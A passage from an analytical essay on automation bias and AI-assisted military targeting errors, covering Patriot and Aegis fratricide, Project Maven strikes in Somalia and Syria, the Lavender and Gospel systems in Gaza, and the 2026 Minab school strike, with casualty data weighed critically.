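General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) traces this trust to problems that began long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the crews' training did not cover this. Units taught routines instead of judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key positions. An Army board of inquiry concluded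 that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

In a briefing soon after the war, the Army acknowledged that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened its officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

Hawley calls such shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense. Some of his evidence weakens that claim, since he had predicted this type of error eleven years earlier and several ordinary fixes might have prevented it. Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, because a new precaution interacted with the automatic mode in a way that the officer in charge apparently did not foresee.

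The Air Force first responded by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the invasion. This rule would have been dangerous if Iraq had fired more ballistic missiles, because crews often have too little time to ask. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement, as Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It also added oversight to the kill chain and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The British reviewer recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check after take-off and that Tornado cockpits warn of every type of IFF failure.

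These changes did not solve the training problem. Hawley wrote that by 2017 courses were not much longer, and soldiers still left their posts before they became expert. Similar errors recurred in tests whenever events departed from the script. He doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that is nearly always right, because long quiet periods dull their attention and leave them unprepared for the rare moments when they must intervene. He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require.

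### Correct data, wrong decision: the *Vincennes*

Crews can also make mistakes when the system gives them correct information, as happened with the Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

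The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, but sailors misread this as a descent. They also reported that it was speeding up towards them and believed they had picked up an identification code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. They had expected an attack and interpreted what they saw as signs of one.

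This is almost the reverse of automation bias, since closer attention to the machine's output would have saved the airliner. But the correct data were hard to read quickly, because the ship's large screens did not show altitude and sailors had to read changing numbers on small displays. A later explanation is that the system reassigned the airliner's track number and the captain asked about the old one, which by then belonged to another aircraft that was descending. If so, the system's handling of track numbers contributed to the misreading.

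### The Red Sea, December 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, also equipped with Aegis, fired at an American F/A-18F Super Hornet that was returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Rescuers recovered both airmen after they ejected. The cruiser also fired at a second Super Hornet, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for one of the missiles.

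The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the 21 December strike on the Houthis. Its IFF equipment and its data link with other ships and aircraft were failing intermittently. Sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working, and they ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the mistake.

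The investigators held the captain responsible because all the information available to him, taken together, did not justify firing. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault affected other ships too, and the service has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The *Gettysburg* case resembles the Tornado case more than the *Vincennes*. In both the *Gettysburg* and Tornado cases, people relied on equipment without knowing it had failed, and a friendly aircraft whose identification fails can look the same as an enemy that does not respond. The United States and Kuwait have also acknowledged the loss of American F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026 as friendly fire, though the cause was still under investigation when New Lines published *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

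### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports cannot show how often crews over-trust machines, because investigators rarely study the occasions when trust was justified. Experiments can compare justified and misplaced trust. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers also measured participants' knowledge of AI and varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

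People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The pattern fits Hawley's description of soldiers who mastered Patriot's routines without learning how it failed, but does not confirm it, because the participants were civilians answering a survey, not soldiers who believed a missile was coming towards them.

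*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The military participants had better calibrated views of AI and were less susceptible to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population and suggests that training in decision-making, including AI-specific training, can reduce the risk.

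That result weakens the claim that soldiers will inevitably defer to machines. It is less reassuring about a weapon crew, who could be less biased than the public and still not reliable enough to supervise a missile. The researchers also caution that some failures would start with senior commanders instead of an individual operator, and they propose experiments on teams. Patriot is a clear example of such failures, because senior officers and trainers had encouraged reliance on the system before any operator saw the Tornado.

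*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that organisations can shape this reliance. It compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that doctrine, training and certification can lead two services to use similar technology differently, and that each can build in bias. It concludes that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed but do not rule out accidents. The *Gettysburg* fired on friendly jets the month after the report was published.

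### Rule-based automation and machine learning

Patriot's engagement logic in 2003 consisted of criteria that people had written, but some lessons of the shootdowns also apply to machine learning. A trained model faces the same base-rate problem when real targets are rare, and the same danger when it is moved from the setting it was designed for into a more crowded one. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that autonomy is most useful when speed matters and communications fail, which is also when operators are most inclined to over-trust it. The isolated battery in Kuwait, with a minute to decide, was in that position.

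Errors in a trained model may differ from the Patriot's. The British board could identify the criteria that had misclassified the Tornado, and engineers could narrow them. In a trained model, the equivalent of those criteria is spread across a very large number of learned values. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an article in Small Wars Journal, draws this contrast between an engineering failure and a misclassification hidden in training data. Developers can retrain the model, but they then have to check whether the new version makes new mistakes.

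Learning from data could also prevent some of these accidents. A model trained on many recorded flights might have recognised a Tornado descending to its base, which the hand-written criteria could not do. It would still have needed training examples of aircraft with broken transponders and of the kind of interference that produces false tracks.

Patriot crews also faced a different decision from staff who choose buildings from a list, because the crews thought a missile was about to hit them and waiting seemed dangerous. Targeting staff are often under less immediate threat and may have longer to check, but they cannot use a coded signal to find out whether a building is friendly.

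## Early Project Maven strikes in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven brought machine learning into American targeting, in place of hand-written criteria like those that misclassified the Tornado. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted software to find vehicles, people and buildings in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, also describes a broader aim of combining live data from drones, radar, satellites and text, studying people's daily movements and tracking targets, so that forces could strike faster.

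Google was Project Maven's first technology partner. The company said the software would only flag images for people to review and would be used only for non-offensive purposes. Google left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. Katrina Manson, a journalist and author of *Project Maven* (2026), disputes Google's description. In an interview carried by techyes, she said that many military operators wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm, but that the military intended the software for targeting.

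The models scanned video and marked objects they classified as, for example, trucks or people. An analyst looked at each mark, and staff took objects that seemed important through the rest of the kill chain. Palantir's Maven Smart System later combined these detections with other feeds on one display. Maven was therefore a decision-support system that mainly helped with finding, fixing and tracking targets. The Pentagon gave Maven Smart System long-term status in March 2026, and the system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

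### How accurate the models were

Developers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there, but a mistaken strike was as dangerous to Somali villagers as to people anywhere else.

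According to Manson, the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which relays these figures, notes that they may not apply to Somalia. The models may have done better there because they had been trained on local video.

Later accuracy figures are higher in good conditions and similar in bad ones. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven falling below 30% in snow. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* cites American officials who told Bloomberg that accuracy can also drop below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. Dense foliage and decoys also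 make identification harder.

A figure of 30% could mean that the model marks three of ten trucks crossing a valley and misses seven. It could also mean that only three of ten objects it marks as trucks are trucks. Analysts then have seven false alarms to catch, and these put civilians at greater risk. Neither figure measures whether the people in a truck are fighters.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that speed, people would have many mistakes to find even if the error rate were low.

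### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars and the American news site The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's analysis, which The Intercept titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, on 18 November 2026. Shabibi compares the two years before December 2017, when Manson says Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, with the two years after.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
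|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The counts come from Airwars, which has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. The group relies heavily on local reports and gives a minimum and a maximum where accounts differ. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, gathered much of the information from before 2019. As of late 2025, the dataset's minimum count of civilian deaths since 2007 was 91. Shabibi's counts for two periods, only four years in all, add up to 104. The figure of 91 covers declared or likely American actions, while the 104 covers alleged strikes, so the higher total may include cases with weaker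 evidence of American responsibility.

US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, reports far fewer deaths. By early 2020 it had acknowledged killing two civilians in more than a decade of strikes, a woman and a child near El Buur in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). AFRICOM's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. AFRICOM has argued that the armed group al-Shabaab, its main target, has an interest in inventing civilian casualties.

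Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and about 19 from more deaths per strike.

The evidence for a higher toll per strike is weaker than it appears from the totals. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap as large as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would occur by chance about 20% of the time. A single event could also change the result. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes a joint American and Somali raid on the village of Bariire in August 2017, which killed ten civilians and led the Somali government to acknowledge errors. If the earlier total leaves out this ground raid, including it would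 raise the toll to about 0.54 deaths per operation, slightly above the rate after Maven arrived.

### The change in strike rules

The United States loosened its strike rules before Maven reached Somalia. In 2016 the Obama administration allowed strikes to protect American and African troops, even if the target posed no immediate threat to an American, according to The War Horse. Officers still had to confirm who the target was and ensure that the strike would not hurt bystanders. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded American special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2019) that this changed the burden of proof for choosing targets. The Trump administration also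 let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors.

The timing suggests that these changes explain much of the rise. Amnesty International counted 14 American strikes in Somalia in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, the Mail & Guardian reported. Strikes more than doubled in 2017, when Maven was present only in the last month, and grew by about a third in 2018, Maven's first full year. Strikes in Yemen and Somalia together more than tripled in Trump's first year in office, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*.

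Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. He also writes that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used it. But he notes that one would expect more strikes from a project meant to find more targets and speed up targeting.

Strikes and reported civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, so the comparison does not support claims that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. It cannot show that Maven caused the rise, or that Maven did no good, because nobody knows how many people would have died under the new rules without it. The software and the rules may also have strengthened each other's effects. Software that finds more targets leads to more strikes only if the rules permit them, and permissive rules have a larger effect when staff have more targets to consider. In that case, there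 would be no single correct way to divide the deaths between the two.

### Data that could separate the two causes

From April to November 2017, American forces operated under the looser rules without Maven. Comparing those months with 2018 would partly test Maven's effect because it would hold the main rule change constant, but it would rest on a few dozen strikes, and the fighting was changing too.

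A better test needs a record of each strike that shows whether staff used a Maven detection, at which step, under which rules and with whose approval. Analysts could then compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and districts. They would also need to know why staff used it, because if staff turned to Maven mainly for hurried strikes, haste rather than Maven could explain a higher death toll. Records of cases in which a detection led a crew to hold fire are just as important, because a count of strikes leaves out attacks that Maven prevented.

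The military can reconstruct a strike in detail when it wants to. The Pentagon's investigation of the El Buur strike, obtained by The Intercept, acknowledged that the woman and child were killed but found that the team had followed standard procedures, Sahan Journal reported. Information about the use of AI is harder to obtain. After American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven had helped identify the targets. One of the strikes in Iraq led to the first civilian death from an AI-assisted attack that the military has acknowledged. Yet in March 2026 the military had no way of knowing whether particular strikes had used AI, according to Airwars. If so, even officials with access to every file could not compare strikes that used AI with those that did not.

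Public data on Somalia have also become poorer, as AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025 (DeCamp 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn 2026) proposes that legislators ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. Asking whether staff log each use of AI would address the most basic gap.

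### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat Ahmad Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

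Helicopters fired on the van. Barakat told NPR that he was holding a wounded friend when another strike tore off his hand (Michigan Public, 2019). The attack killed both friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, who were 27 and 30 according to Airwars. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The military has justified the attack in several ways. Days after the raid, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed" (WFDD). A defence official later told NPR that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on American helicopters (Connecticut Public, 2023). The military's June 2020 assessment instead concluded that the men posed a threat because they had not heeded warning fire. This included two volleys near the village at the start of the operation,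 meant to keep civilians indoors (Michigan Public, 2023). Barakat says he and his friends saw no such warning.

The assessment also relied on a pilot who thought he saw explosions from the van after the first strikes, which could have meant it carried weapons. He then fired a rocket at the men as they fled. Central Florida Public Media (2023) reported that the Pentagon could not confirm what caused the explosions and that its files contain no record of anyone contacting Barakat. Relatives said the cousins ran a van service and were not combatants, according to Michigan Public (2020). A former Pentagon official who reviewed photographs of the shrapnel thought it came from rockets that American helicopters fire.

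Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* reports that the military considered evidence from NPR and Airwars and still found, in a 14-page review, that it had harmed no civilians. In 2023 Central Command called the allegations "not credible" and said it had no plans to reassess them. It then opened a second review, and in 2024 told NPR that the review would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. Shabibi reports that Central Command had not released the result as of November 2026.

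The public evidence favours Barakat, because the official case rests on the van's movements and on unexplained explosions. If he is right, this was a military AI accident that killed two people, far fewer than the lowest threshold for a catastrophe. If the men were fighters, the attack was deliberate, no matter how the van was found.

The account of Maven's role rests on one book, and Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* grades the evidence as press reporting only. If the account is correct, AI contributed to the strike. It may have been decisive, since people had missed the van, although they might have noticed it moments later. Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake, if there was one, was the human judgement that the people inside were hostile, which a more accurate model would not have corrected.

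### Whether AI makes strikes more precise

Asked about Shabibi's findings, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, and that it leaves the military better prepared to fight in a "responsible, precise" way. A reasonable argument for this is that people concentrate on the target and miss what happens around it, as they apparently did at Barisha, while software can keep monitoring the surrounding area. A warning about the approaching vehicle could have given the soldiers time to block the road or signal clearly to the driver. Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian harm, told NPR that forces often use lethal force when they only want a vehicle to stop, and that the misunderstanding then escalates.

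Better recognition could also help prevent errors like the El Buur strike, which killed a woman and child travelling in a truck. But Maven's early accuracy figures make it doubtful that its first models could have reliably recognised a child in a passenger seat from a drone. Even a good model protects civilians only if its detections can be used to call off a strike as easily as to launch one.

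## Machine-made target lists in Gaza

Maven's first models marked objects in video, and analysts decided which ones mattered. In the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israel reportedly used software that went further, proposing which buildings to bomb and which people to kill. Most public knowledge of these systems comes from the English-language +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, whose sources were anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military rejects their central claims.

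### Lists of buildings

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes attacks on buildings that the army believes militants use. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) cites seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, who described a system that generates targets almost automatically. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, has said that the army once found about 50 bombing targets a year and that the Gospel could produce about 100 a day, according to OhmyNews' *위력 아닌 '속도', 군사 AI가 가져온 가장 서늘한 변화*. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel had helped it find fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

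People decided what counted as a target. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets Israel bombed were what the army calls "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that Israel hit them to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. A senior air force officer said that each of these attacks had a legitimate military target. Both statements could be true of a tower with a Hamas office on one floor.

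### Scores for people

Lavender is software that proposes people as targets. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described it in *Lavender*, based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. Developers gave the software records of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

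Lavender's inputs came from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on the system in June 2026. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), they list phone locations, payments, video footage and family relationships among the available data. Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, which developers use when they have some confirmed examples of what they are looking for but no firm knowledge about everyone else. Such a model measures how closely a person resembles known militants. People have to investigate a sample of those with high scores to learn how often the scores are wrong.

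In a 2021 book written under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave examples of signs that could help identify militants, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months and changing address often. If Lavender used signs like these, the war would have made it less reliable, because people who flee bombing also change address and lose their phones or lend them to relatives. The training data may also have caused errors. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to pick out other civilians.

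A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that officers lowered the threshold score for attacks on days when they had too few. With the lower threshold, the software sometimes proposed police officers and civil defence staff as targets. The list peaked at about 37,000 people.

### The check before a strike

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to bomb someone at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as a target who could be bombed at home. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by the Lavender system and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's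 lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, just long enough to confirm from the voice that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman using a militant's phone, but not the most common error B. described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Automation bias, which the experiments described earlier measured, is only part of the explanation, because the officers said their superiors told them to defer to the software.

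Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted officers when they came home. Two sources said the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and on several occasions authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. B. said the limit for junior targets later fell to five and then rose again. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs, which could bring down a whole house, on junior targets to save more expensive ones.

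### What the military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and says it is not a list of people the military may attack. IDF directives require an analyst to examine every target independently. They also require commanders to weigh the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, which contradicts the fixed limits that the officers described. The IDF adds that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and it denies having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

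The IDF's denial that it predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He described a tool that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants and said that his unit set the threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender. The IDF may regard such a score as one entry in a database, in which case the dispute is partly about words. UPI (2024) reported that IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to increase the number of targets.

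The disagreement about human checks matters more. Officers under pressure may skip an independent examination that a directive requires, so the IDF's description of its rules does not refute the officers' description of their work. Six people gave +972 broadly consistent accounts, and some of the six defended the system. But all six were anonymous, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot test their claims unless the IDF opens its systems.

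### Reporting since 2025

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, and that officers had used them to prepare air strikes. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services the following month. The same outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence database named about 47,000 militants and listed 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when Gaza's health authorities counted about 53,000 deaths. The 8,900 made up 17% of that total. The IDF disputed the figures, and counting militants whom Israel had not identified would raise the share. The data cover every kind of attack, so they do not show how accurate Lavender was.

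In September 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejects. The finding concerns the intent behind the whole campaign and does not settle how officers used one program. The documentary *Naza* (2026), which Abraham made with Rachel Szor, examines the army's methods through soldiers who took part. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

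Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, defends Lavender as unavoidable. She argues that Israel had to work quickly because Hamas held more than 240 hostages, allies wanted a short war and other enemies were attacking. According to the summary in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, she adds that human analysts also make mistakes and that checking everything by hand might have pushed the army towards less precise methods. Her argument about speed is weakened by B.'s account of days when officers were short of targets and lowered the threshold to find more.

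### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people before anyone decided on a strike. That is only about one in 600 of the Gaza residents who were not militants, but even a low error rate produces many false targets when most of the people screened are not militants. Patriot crews faced the same base-rate problem.

The 10% figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone would leave a plausible range of about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people. The checkers tested for affiliation with Hamas, which runs Gaza's police and ministries, so they might have counted a police clerk as a correct result. The error rate would also have changed as the threshold moved, because people with lower scores are more likely to be mistakes. If 10% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores and 25% of the next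 17,000 were not militants, the list would include 6,250 mistakes, or about 17% of the total.

Estimating deaths from these figures requires multiplying the number of wrongly marked people by the share the army bombed and by the number killed in each strike. Many people on the list may never have been attacked. The army did not bomb junior targets in high-rise buildings, for example, because that would have taken a more expensive bomb. But a strike on the wrong man usually killed others too. According to UN figures, 1,340 families lost 6,120 members in the first month of the war, an average of between four and five each. The table assumes five deaths per strike and uses invented values for the share bombed, to show how much the estimate depends on it.

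| Error rate | Wrongly marked, out of 37,000 | Deaths if the army bombed 1 in 100 of them | Deaths if it bombed 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,850 | About 90 | About 925 |
| 10% | 3,700 | 185 | 1,850 |
| 20% | 7,400 | 370 | 3,700 |

The calculation leaves out civilians who died beside men whom Lavender had marked correctly, and they may well have been more numerous.

### Accident or accepted error rate

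When Lavender correctly marked a militant, officers expected the strike to kill civilians near him, so those deaths were not accidents. The deaths of a man Lavender marked by mistake and of the relatives killed with him are harder to classify.

On one reading, their deaths were accidents. The army was trying to kill militants, and B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on police officers and civil defence staff. Every weapon fails at some known rate. Artillery crews know that some shells will land wide, and people still call it an accident when a shell meant for a trench hits a farmhouse. Tests had shown before 2003 that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the loss of the Tornado was still an accident. If foreseeing some errors made all of them deliberate, few military errors would count as accidents.

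The other reading is that the deaths resulted from a policy. The Patriot crews did not know about the weakness in their system, whereas commanders in Gaza reportedly measured Lavender's error rate, judged it acceptable and dropped checks that would have caught many of the mistakes. One source said that "mistakes were treated statistically". Woodcock and Rehak call the harm "pre-programmed". A source who discussed the bombing of homes with +972 in 2023 said that nothing happened by accident, because the army knew roughly how many civilians each strike would kill. More checking was possible, since a hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in 37 days. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and a force can break that rule without wanting to kill any particular civilian.

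Whether the misidentifications were accidents depends largely on whose account is right. If analysts examined every target independently, as the IDF says, any man killed because he was wrongly identified died by accident. If the officers are right, the army accepted about one mistake in ten, and mistakes up to that rate were part of the plan. Even then, errors beyond the accepted rate could be accidents. In the example above, Lavender wrongly marked 6,250 people when commanders expected 3,700, so the commanders had not knowingly accepted the other 2,550. Officers who lowered the threshold and saw police officers appear on the list would have had more reason to expect such errors.

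Forecasts of a military AI accident depend heavily on whether these deaths count as accidents and as one event. If they do, 20 mistaken strikes that killed five people each would reach the threshold of hundreds, and 200 would reach thousands. Two hundred strikes would be about one for every twenty of the 3,700 wrongly marked people, so the first AI catastrophe may have happened in late 2023. Treating the strikes as one event is debatable because the individual mistakes had different causes, such as borrowed phones and shared names, but the decision to act on the list with almost no checking linked them.

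If the deaths were the result of policy, the first large military AI accident may still lie ahead, and a forecast limited to accidents leaves out one of the deadliest reported uses of military AI. Lists of AI incidents avoid this problem by counting harm regardless of intent. In one such list, the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024) includes the case because military attacks using AI harmed civilians, and records that UN special rapporteurs called the attacks crimes against humanity. A forecaster who counts only accidents has to decide whether to include errors that a force has measured and accepted. If these are excluded, a force could lower its accident count by measuring its software's error rate and approving it, while killing just as many people by mistake.

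## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

Officers described mistakes across many strikes in Gaza, whereas a mistake about one building in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people in a single morning, most of them children. American officials have told reporters that planners mistook an elementary school for a military facility. They also said some staff relied too much on Maven, the targeting software whose early models marked objects in drone video over Somalia. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

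### A school on an old military site

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, on land that had once belonged to the base. Military Times reports that Amnesty International used satellite images to determine that the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's reconstruction, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, found that the separating walls and entrances appeared complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website.

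In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets, so the site kept its label as a Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes this database as dating from the 1980s and still relying heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Outdated entries were not limited to Minab, as some American target data on Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

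Analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry. Old imagery cannot fully explain this. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, so they would date from about 2019, when the walls had been up for about two years and the soccer pitch was already there. If the images were reasonably sharp, a careful look should have raised doubts.

### 28 February

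In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault on Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that this left less time to settle the targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and they put the Guard's navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, high on the list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and the system's recommendations for the first day included it.

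Commanders had other chances to catch the error. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether US Central Command, which ran the operation, ordered it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises CNN's reporting, in which officials said that senior commanders, for "expediency", had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence on Iranian targets, and that this led directly to the strike.

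American and Israeli air strikes began at 9:45 a.m. on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. By 10, school staff were reportedly asking parents to collect their children, according to The American Prospect's *Negligence in Action* (2026). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds. The provincial governor put the time of the strike at 10:45, according to Amnesty International, which could not speak directly with victims' families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet.

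The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had chosen many of them beforehand, so the average does not measure how long anyone examined each target.

### The death toll

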